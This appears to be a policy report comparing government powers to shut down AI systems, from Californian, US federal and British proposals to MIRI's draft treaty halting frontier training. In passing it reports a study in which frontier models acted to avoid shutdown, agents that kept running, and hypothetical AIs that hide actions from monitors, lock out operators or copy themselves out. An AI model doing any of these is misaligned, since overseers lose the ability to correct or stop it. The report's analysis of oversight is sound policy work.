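SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers of the largest models from starting training until they could carry out a "full shutdown." No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law, and a judge could then have issued an order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, even though a smaller model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. Amodei writes that he had mixed feelings about the bill. In 2025 the state passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

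Newsom returned to the subject after the summer's incidents with executive order N-9-26, signed on September 18, 2026, which gave experts two months to recommend changes to state law. They were to consider independent monitors for frontier developers, safety plans and an emergency shutoff (Wright, 2026, *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*). The advisers included Hadfield (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). At that stage the proposal was to make companies build a "kill switch" and have independent third parties work inside them. Newsom had also signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for independent verification.

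The recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than the proposal of two months earlier, which called for companies to build an off switch. The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

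Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power for state officials to stop systems "they deem dangerous". If that became the legal test, it would hardly be a standard, but the legislature can still write a better one. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

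Giving a state the power to order shutdowns raises its own problem of legitimacy. Many of the leading developers are based in California, so a state order there could take a model away from users in Texas or France, who have no vote in California. If federal officials had a shutdown power too, either government could act without the other. As with the rule that lets any one of three officials order a shutdown, officials would catch more real dangers but also issue more needless orders.

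As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would block new state rules for developers on transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. It does not mention state shutdown orders. California could therefore keep its off switch but lose the testing officials would rely on to decide when to use it. Trahan's revised outline might avoid this because it would preserve stricter state laws.

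### The designs compared

The table leaves out California's plan because the proposed shutdown power has no statutory text yet. The Anthropic column combines all the safeguards in the company's framework, although the framework presents them as options that lawmakers can mix.

| Test | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's court option | Two of three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set in advance | Partly: four kinds of incident, loosely defined | Partly: clear harm thresholds, loose meaning of "imminent" | Yes: four listed violations | Needs a separate rule |
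| Reviewable evidence | Weak: no standard of evidence | Yes: written findings, and the developer sees the evidence at a hearing | Yes: published reports and a court case | Only if approvers can demand it |
| Decision-maker without a stake | No: one secretary | No: one secretary, informed by verifiers | Mostly: a judge | Only if they answer to different people |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90-day periods without a limit on renewals | Yes for provisional remedies | Needs a separate rule |
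| Prompt review | Partly: early access to a court, but no deadline for a ruling | Partly: a quick hearing, but a long wait for a court | Yes: a court has to uphold the remedy | Happens before the order |
| Equal treatment | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Yes | Needs a separate rule |

Anthropic's option looks strongest in theory, partly because it is an outline while the two bills are detailed legal texts. But it is the slowest to respond to a danger that an evaluator hasn't assessed. A voting rule determines only who decides, so it would have to be part of a larger law.

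### Whether approvals take too long

People who want one official in charge can reply that a cyberattack may spread while three people arrange to meet. Perez writes that a stop can fail because nobody presses the button or because somebody presses it without cause. Extra approvals reduce the second kind of failure and can increase the first.

The delays so far had other causes. In July, OpenAI's agents kept running because staff missed or misjudged the warnings, not because anyone was waiting for approval. In June, officials went from Jassy's warning to Lutnick's letter in about a day. Two cases can't show that approval delays will never matter, especially if attacks become faster, but they suggest that better detection would often save more time than removing an approval requirement.

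A law can also put most of the checks after the first order. One official could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse within days unless a judge or an independent panel approved it. Narrower orders could need less approval. For example, an official could suspend a single account for longer than a whole model before needing approval.

This would still allow some abuse. A developer could lose many customers during a week offline at a product launch, and the threat of one might win concessions. The FRONTIER Act limits repeated use by barring a second provisional order based on the same facts, a rule worth copying.

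A short first order is easier to justify than a long one because a few needless days offline would cost money and disrupt users, while a few days of delay in a real emergency could kill people. As the weeks pass, a needless shutdown does more harm, and officials have had time to gather evidence.

By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review is too long. Seven days, as in surveillance law, would be a better starting point, though perhaps too short for a technical dispute. Anthropic published its comparison of Fable 5 with other models eighteen days after the letter. If a judge found the evidence incomplete after a week, they could extend the order by two weeks to allow time for a similar comparison.

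## The case against a government shutdown power

Some opponents would reject even a seven-day order that a judge had to confirm. They object for several reasons, and answering one objection often does not answer the others. The British government has argued that blocking a model in one country achieves little. Other critics think that the off switch would be dangerous, that too many services that depend on the model would fail with it, or that developers should decide because they understand their systems best.

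### The British amendment

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security rules for essential computer networks to more companies, including data center operators. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, wrote it with help from ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two from the Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

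Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) could have given ministers the power to shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

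The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data center operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and rehearse for emergencies. Failing to do so would have been a criminal offense.

This test is stricter than the one in H.R. 9917, which would allow an order because a system hid one action from a monitor. But the amendment set no time limit on a shutdown and did not require it to be proportionate. It let the High Court cancel requirements and award compensation, but expressly offered that route only to operators facing enforcement action. An operator that obeyed the first order would probably have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

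Supporters argued mainly from sovereignty. In a June 2 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said Britain was "not truly sovereign as long as we are helpless to act". Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, gave two examples of when the power would help, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*: criminals using British data centers for cyberattacks, and a developer building superintelligent AI on British soil. The text doesn't fit the second case well, because it required a system that was already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, and that had already contributed to a security or operational failure. A laboratory training a dangerous model in secret would have met neither condition.

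In early September, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones brought a similar proposal to the House of Lords as a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Ministers seemed interested at first. On September 4, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

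A week later the Cabinet Office opposed the off switch, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Parliament could still have passed the proposal, but the government's opposition made that unlikely.

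### What a shutdown in one country can do

A national AI shutdown makes people in that country safer only if the harm comes from using the model there. A British recall of contaminated food, by contrast, makes people in Britain safer even if shops in France go on selling it.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent starts deleting patient records. Ending the hospital's access to the model would stop the damage, even if the model runs on a server in Virginia. If the system runs in a data center near London, cutting the power would stop that copy. But if criminals abroad use an American model to attack the hospital, blocking the model in Britain would not stop them. The Cabinet Office is right about this last case, and it is an important one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the leading models come from American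 and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction.

For the hospital's own agent, the government has proposed a narrower power in the same bill. Its amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using or disable a product from a supplier anywhere in the world if using it could threaten national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister would normally have to consult the provider and the supplier first. The amendments don't mention AI, but they cover services of any kind, which presumably includes a hosted model.

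This power largely avoids the futility objection because it applies to British users, not foreign developers. But it would cover only organizations that ministers had listed in regulations, and a minister could keep an order secret on national security grounds. It also wouldn't stop a dangerous system in a British data center if no essential service was using the system.

In October the government proposed another clause, which would let officials inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause would help officials detect danger but would not by itself let them stop a model.

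The September rejection may not be final. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the MPs' committee on September 23 that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's November report listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in British law. Chris Bloore, a member of the committee, had sponsored Sobel's amendment.

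Supporters of a shutdown power can also reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. By late May, open-source projects had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If a shutdown kept the best tool for exploiting such flaws from attackers for three months, the projects could patch many more.

A shutdown gains more time the further the stopped model is ahead of the best one still available. The US government can withdraw an American model worldwide, as it did in June, so the objection that shutdowns are futile is weaker for the US than for the UK. But Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable, so taking Fable offline gained no time for that task.

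Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more pessimistic version of the objection. He told the BBC that a country that switches off access to a model would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". A British off switch couldn't prevent that, because Britain can't delay what American companies build. Sobel later introduced a private member's bill against developing superintelligence in Britain and beyond, but such bills rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on keeping AI under human control.

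The futility objection therefore shows that Britain couldn't protect itself alone from a superintelligence built abroad, but it isn't a reason to reject a power to stop systems in Britain's own hospitals and data centers.

### The off switch as a target

The security objection applies even in a country that controls the leading developers. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece about H.R. 9917, imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. An off switch that needs one of those passwords would be useless. The writers, who are lawyers and technologists, argue that a mandatory switch wouldn't fix this problem and would "invite new risks and dangers" for infrastructure. In an extract from the piece, they call for rigorous testing,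 security by design and resilience instead.

The main risk is that someone other than the government uses the switch. If one mechanism can stop many AI systems, an attacker who breaks into it can stop them without breaking into each one. Attackers have already targeted emergency shutdown systems. In 2017, a group used malware now called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which could have let them disable its protection against explosions and toxic leaks. The intrusion was discovered because it accidentally shut the plant down. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the wrong position.

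British MPs raised a similar worry on June 16, when they had Sobel's amendment and many others before them. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records one MP saying that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The MP believed somebody could have disabled the two countries' entire public transport networks.

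How serious this risk is depends on what the law makes companies build. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, rather than operate a switch directly. Developers of hosted models already have the controls to do this, and an attacker who can reach those controls can misuse them today. The law would add the risk of a forged order, but staff could check an order by calling the department back, and the company could require two people to approve it.

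This objection applies more strongly to Sobel's amendment because it would have required new shutdown equipment in data centers and a direct channel from the minister. If that channel could cut the power without anyone at the data center acting, a hostile state would have a very strong reason to break into it. The amendment didn't require the channel to work that way, and Parliament could have prohibited that design. The chemical industry kept its shutdown systems after Triton, and the sensible lesson was to isolate them better.

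An attacker might also provoke the government into using the switch. Most kinds of incident covered by H.R. 9917 require no harm, so a hostile state could try to trick an American model into hiding something from a monitor, hoping officials would take the model offline. This would be harder if the law required actual harm, or if it required officials to show their evidence soon after the order.

The other part of the security objection is that defenders use these models too. Suppose attackers are using a hosted model to break into power companies, and the companies are using the same model to find and repair the flaws. If officials take it offline for everyone, the companies lose it while they are under attack, and the attackers may switch to an open-weight model. Security teams made much the same complaint when they lost access to Mythos in June.

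A narrower order would often let defenders keep using the model. Officials could suspend the attackers' accounts, or exempt an approved list of defenders, as Lutnick did for Mythos two weeks after the cut-off. If they drew up the list in advance, the exemption could apply from the first hour. But if the model is out of control, defenders shouldn't rely on it, and an exemption would keep a dangerous model running. Defenders would then need a model from another developer, and would have to be ready to use it.

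The security objection is a strong argument against a switch that the government operates remotely, and against shutting a model down for everyone when suspending a few accounts would be enough. It is a much weaker argument against a legal power to give orders to a company's staff.

### Services that rely on the model

An off switch would do damage even if it were perfectly secure and officials used it properly. A hospital may use a model to schedule operations, or a utility may use one to predict demand, and taking the model offline would harm their services even though they did nothing wrong. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organizations to plan for one.

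The objection is strongest against shutting down a whole data center. Sobel told the Commons that almost all digital activity relies on equipment housed in data centers. Another MP in the same debate quoted figures from the competition regulator showing that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 percent of Britain's public cloud market. Cutting the power to one of their data centers to stop an AI system could also take down unrelated payroll and medical records systems. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that officials who don't know which services depend on which systems may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling infrastructure far beyond the incident.

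Its alternative is layered containment, in which organizations would keep a register of the models they use and what relies on each, so that somebody could isolate the dangerous part and leave the rest running. This is also a reason to direct orders at a particular model or account where possible, and to cut a data center's power only when nothing else works.

Switching back to an earlier model can reduce the damage further, though the work might be slower and less accurate. Developers already do something similar on a small scale. For example, Fable's filters passed risky requests to a weaker model.

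Suppose shutting down a model for a day would cost the services that use it $200 million, and would prevent $10 billion in damage if the danger were real. The shutdown would be worth it only if the chance of real danger was above 2 percent. If fallbacks preserved nine-tenths of the services' value, the cost would fall to $20 million and the threshold to 0.2 percent. With good fallbacks, officials could reasonably act on weaker evidence, and a mistaken order would do less harm.

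A fallback has to be in place before the emergency, and it may still fail. An older model may share the flaw that made the newer one dangerous, especially if both come from one developer, or it may run in the data center that has just lost power. Staff may also have forgotten how to do the work without AI. H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary only to consider including backups in the rules, and would not require a hospital to have one.

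Organizations need fallbacks even in a country that rejects a shutdown power, because their supplier might have a technical failure, go bankrupt or receive an order from another government. The American order in June cut off Britain without warning, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*. A British off switch wouldn't protect against such an order. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

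The reply to the dependence objection works for a short, narrow shutdown order if users have a tested backup. Few organizations have had reason to test one, so much of the objection stands for now. The objection will get stronger if hospitals and utilities hand more work to AI without keeping another way to do it.

### Leaving the decision with developers

Developers can read the logs, know how their models behave and can stop a test without first proving anything to an official. They may also be better at choosing a narrow fix. In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs argues that AI is best regulated inside the companies that build it. He points out that governments would otherwise have to watch how everyone uses AI, and he accuses the US government of using regulation as a "cudgel" against Anthropic. Kennedy's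 Senate bill would similarly leave companies to decide when to use their off switches.

Microsoft has described how companies might keep control of their own systems. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

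Nadella's comparison is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is malicious. Banks limit what their traders can do without assuming they are thieves. The person with the stop button would also be close to the work and could halt one task without affecting other customers.

However, the code was still a draft in September, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Writing down that a model must accept shutdown doesn't ensure that it will, and TechRound mentions a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models acted to avoid being shut down. Neither the code nor Nadella's advice is really an argument against a government power, because a government order would also be easier to carry out if models reliably accepted shutdown.

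The developers' case is strongest on questions of fact. In June, Anthropic's account of how little the bypass revealed held up better than the administration's. An official who had asked for a comparison with other models before acting might not have sent the letter.

But knowing a system well doesn't guarantee a good decision. In July, OpenAI's staff had better information than any official, and the test still continued. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the technology company Eximion, told TechRound that letting developers decide leaves the decision with "the same institutions that are rewarded for shipping capability". He would let laboratories keep their own emergency stop but give the formal authority to a public body with technical staff, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight.

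A developer may be the best judge of whether a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but that expertise doesn't entitle it to accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. The MPs' committee says in its November report that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Its chair, Liam Byrne, was blunter when the inquiry opened, saying "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", as quoted in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

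American food law offers a compromise. Companies recall most unsafe food themselves. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to order a recall, but it generally has to give the company a chance to act first, and it didn't issue its first mandatory order until 2018. The power can influence companies even when officials don't use it, because companies know that an order may follow if they refuse to act.

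A similar rule for AI would let the developer choose how to stop the danger by a deadline, perhaps an hour in an emergency, and let officials step in if it failed or refused. This would use most of what developers know without giving them the final decision. It would not help when the developer hasn't noticed the problem, and an official might privately threaten an order for political ends.

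## The case for an international power to halt AI

The British government argued that blocking a model at home would not stop people abroad from developing or misusing it. Some researchers agree, and conclude that the world needs an international power to halt AI. Their main worry is superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten every country, wherever it was built, so a government that stops only its own developers does little more than delay the danger.

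Barnett and Scher, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set out a plan on this basis in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They think the present course of AI development is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, and they want a worldwide halt to frontier AI, possibly for decades. But they recognize that most governments don't agree, so for now they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

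### Building the means before deciding to use them

Barnett and Scher call this option an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI development and deployment everywhere for a long time. The authority might be the US government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states.

Governments could build the capacity to halt AI development without committing to use it. They could also want it for other reasons, since being able to monitor AI development would help against terrorists. This capacity has to exist in advance because nobody can locate the world's AI chips, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty in the week after an emergency.

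A halt would have up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate danger, such as a system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium lasting until researchers could justify continuing.

Barnett and Scher leave open what should trigger a halt. Their candidates include dangerous results on tests of a model's abilities and the crossing of red lines that countries agreed on beforehand. Halting over a false alarm would be expensive, but waiting too long might make a halt useless.

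Some of MIRI's own work supports acting sooner. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping open the option to halt AI, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. The option also loses value while governments wait, since chips spread and training gets cheaper.

### A limit on training

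The idea of limiting AI by treaty is older than MIRI's plan. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft worldwide moratorium that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed, with fifteen articles. It limits the computation that developers may use to train a model, whether or not there has been a warning sign. The computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

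| Computation used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings, because breaking the training limit of 10²⁴ operations with so few would take about two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic pace, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² operations in roughly seven days.

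Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting computation, a cruder measure that inspectors can check. The agreement's technical body could also order a developer to pause a monitored training run if it produced worrying abilities.

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it. Developers could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

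A halt to development is therefore different from an order to stop one deployed system. If this agreement had taken effect the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, the public could have kept using it, but Anthropic would have had to abandon any larger successor. Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline but did not forbid Anthropic to train the next model. A halt to training also wouldn't help a hospital whose AI agent was deleting records. Governments that want protection from both deployed systems and future ones need both powers.

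The draft's focus on training is a weakness if existing models can do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not bring superintelligence much closer, and accepted that controlling inference would require more invasive measures. After talking to the heads of two AI laboratories, Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. If so, developers could obey the limit on training while their models looked for ways around it.

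Better methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested in a December 2025 analysis that the fall might be as fast as sixtyfold a year, in which case the same change would take little more than a year.

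The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training as well, much as the United States restricted atomic research after 1945. This ban is harder to justify than a limit on computation, and harder to enforce, because a few people can find a more efficient method without a data center. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but see no way to do without it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments could interview and track many of them.

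### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a facility it had declared. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power demand, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The legal limit is therefore far below the size that a foreign government could reliably detect. To find smaller clusters, governments would search chip makers' sales records and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

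New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. However, China is building its own supply chain, so tracking may become harder.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and any chips they could not check would have to stay off. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so connecting them with slow cables can make large-scale training impractical while still allowing a chatbot to run. Inspectors could also measure a site's power use, or rerun a sample of the work its operator had declared and compare the results.

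Monitoring a halt would at first require people on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring devices built into chips that are secure enough to resist a rival state. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* likewise found that most plans for a halt rely on tools at an early stage of development. It recommends that countries start tracking hardware soon, because tracking gets harder the longer they wait.

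A country that suspected another of hiding a project could ask for a challenge inspection. If the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and leaving their spies free to gather more.

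### The Sanders and Casar bill

A country could also halt development by itself. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

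People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Nobody could undo this if officials had misjudged the system. H.R. 9917, by contrast, would require a company to preserve the weights of a model it shut down.

Such a misjudgment is quite possible because the definition is broad. In the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, it includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could find that this already describes some models on sale in 2026. The permanent ban would then take deployed products offline as well as halt development. The MIRI draft's definition is much narrower, covering only systems that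 could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, though President Trump could still veto the bill.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Sanders and Casar seem aware of the problem, since their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think a domestic halt could help secure such agreements by showing other governments that the United States took the danger seriously enough to make sacrifices, and by giving American diplomats time to negotiate while the country still had a lead.

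### What governments have agreed so far

On November 30, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to conclude during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
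- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first guardrail comes closest to an off switch, but it doesn't say who would step in or with what legal power. The compact has no agreed text yet. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute's letter to Burnham said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. These limitations are a reason to have a way to stop such systems, which the four guardrails only hint at.

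The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but their public statements are general. They held their first dialogue on AI in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House summit that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's account of the talks said that AI should stay "always under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). Xi urged safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control'*).

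Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The two leaders also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), although the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

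These statements don't commit either country to stopping anything. A government can keep a human in charge of every weapon and still train larger models as fast as it can. Roytburg notes that China is also promoting open-weight models abroad. This is hard to reconcile with a future halt because nobody can recall published weights.

Scher and colleagues describe a path to their agreement that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by direct channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and then binding limits. The September channel is one of the early steps. No government has published anything as detailed as the four MIRI researchers' text. In the version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still said the political will for the agreement did not exist.

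### Who would hold the power

The authority to order a halt could belong to an international body, a few powerful states, or each government within its own borders. MIRI's drafts have moved from the first option towards the second. An earlier version assigned verification to a central authority, while the 2025 text leaves most of it to the United States and China. The director of the 2025 text's technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

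MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the Executive Council would consist of these two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". Other members could recommend changes to the agreement but could not vote on them. This is realistic, since no halt can work if either leading country refuses it. But countries such as France and India would have to let two foreign governments set limits on their companies. After the June cut-off, a French politician warned that a dependent country can be unplugged. Under this agreement, other countries could also forbid France to build an alternative.

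Leaving each state to act at home avoids this problem but brings back the British government's objection. Every version of an international power to halt AI depends on domestic law. Inspectors can report an illegal training run in Texas, but the US government has to make the company stop. A government that lacks the power to halt its own developers can't credibly promise other countries that it will stop them.

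### Would rivals cheat?

A country that trained a superintelligence in secret while others obeyed the halt might gain a decisive advantage, and countries would suspect one another of trying. MIRI answers that training at the largest scale needs a large data center, which spies can find. This argument is fairly convincing for the way developers trained frontier models in 2025, but less so for small clusters, new methods or research by models that already exist.

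Countries outside the agreement could still pursue dangerous AI projects. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter those projects even if some countries never joined. Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which inspired the draft, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, an AI agreement would have to be more effective than the nuclear treaty has been.

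Under the draft agreement, if sanctions failed, a member could sabotage or bomb a data center on "credible evidence" that its owner was working towards superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The Executive Council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high if rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Those ratings overstate the difference, because the draft, written by their colleagues, also relies on the threat of sabotage.

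Abecassis, one of the draft's four authors, compares the agreement to a defensive alliance and points out that former enemies have joined forces against an urgent shared threat. Those enemies generally agreed that the threat was real, but Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax ten days before he met Xi at the White House.

### The power of the body itself

Whoever could halt AI everywhere would know where the world's advanced chips were, decide what people could use them for and keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They argue that the alternative is worse because, without a halt, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the first superintelligence. Barnett and Scher add that a treaty with the same rules for every member is harder to abuse than one country's dominance. Even so, they rate the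 risk of the world locking in a bad regime under a halt as medium, and the halt's other main risks as low.

This answer depends on superintelligence being near and on its makers being able to control it. Someone who doubts either will see much less reason for new surveillance and a ban on research. That reader could more easily accept Barnett and Scher's original request than the full agreement, since governments could count chips and practice inspections without banning anything.

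The agreement is also much easier to enter than to end. Emergency changes expire after 30 days, but the main limits have no expiry date, and relaxing them requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the halt in force after everyone else had decided it was safe to lift it. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

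## Whether a shutdown order could stop an AI system

Most of the proposals described so far concern who may order an AI system to stop. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether such an order would work. Lieu and Moran expect a developer to be able to carry out an order from one government, while the MIRI researchers think only a worldwide halt would be enough. Whether an order would work depends largely on where the system is running and who controls the machines.

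### Levels of intervention

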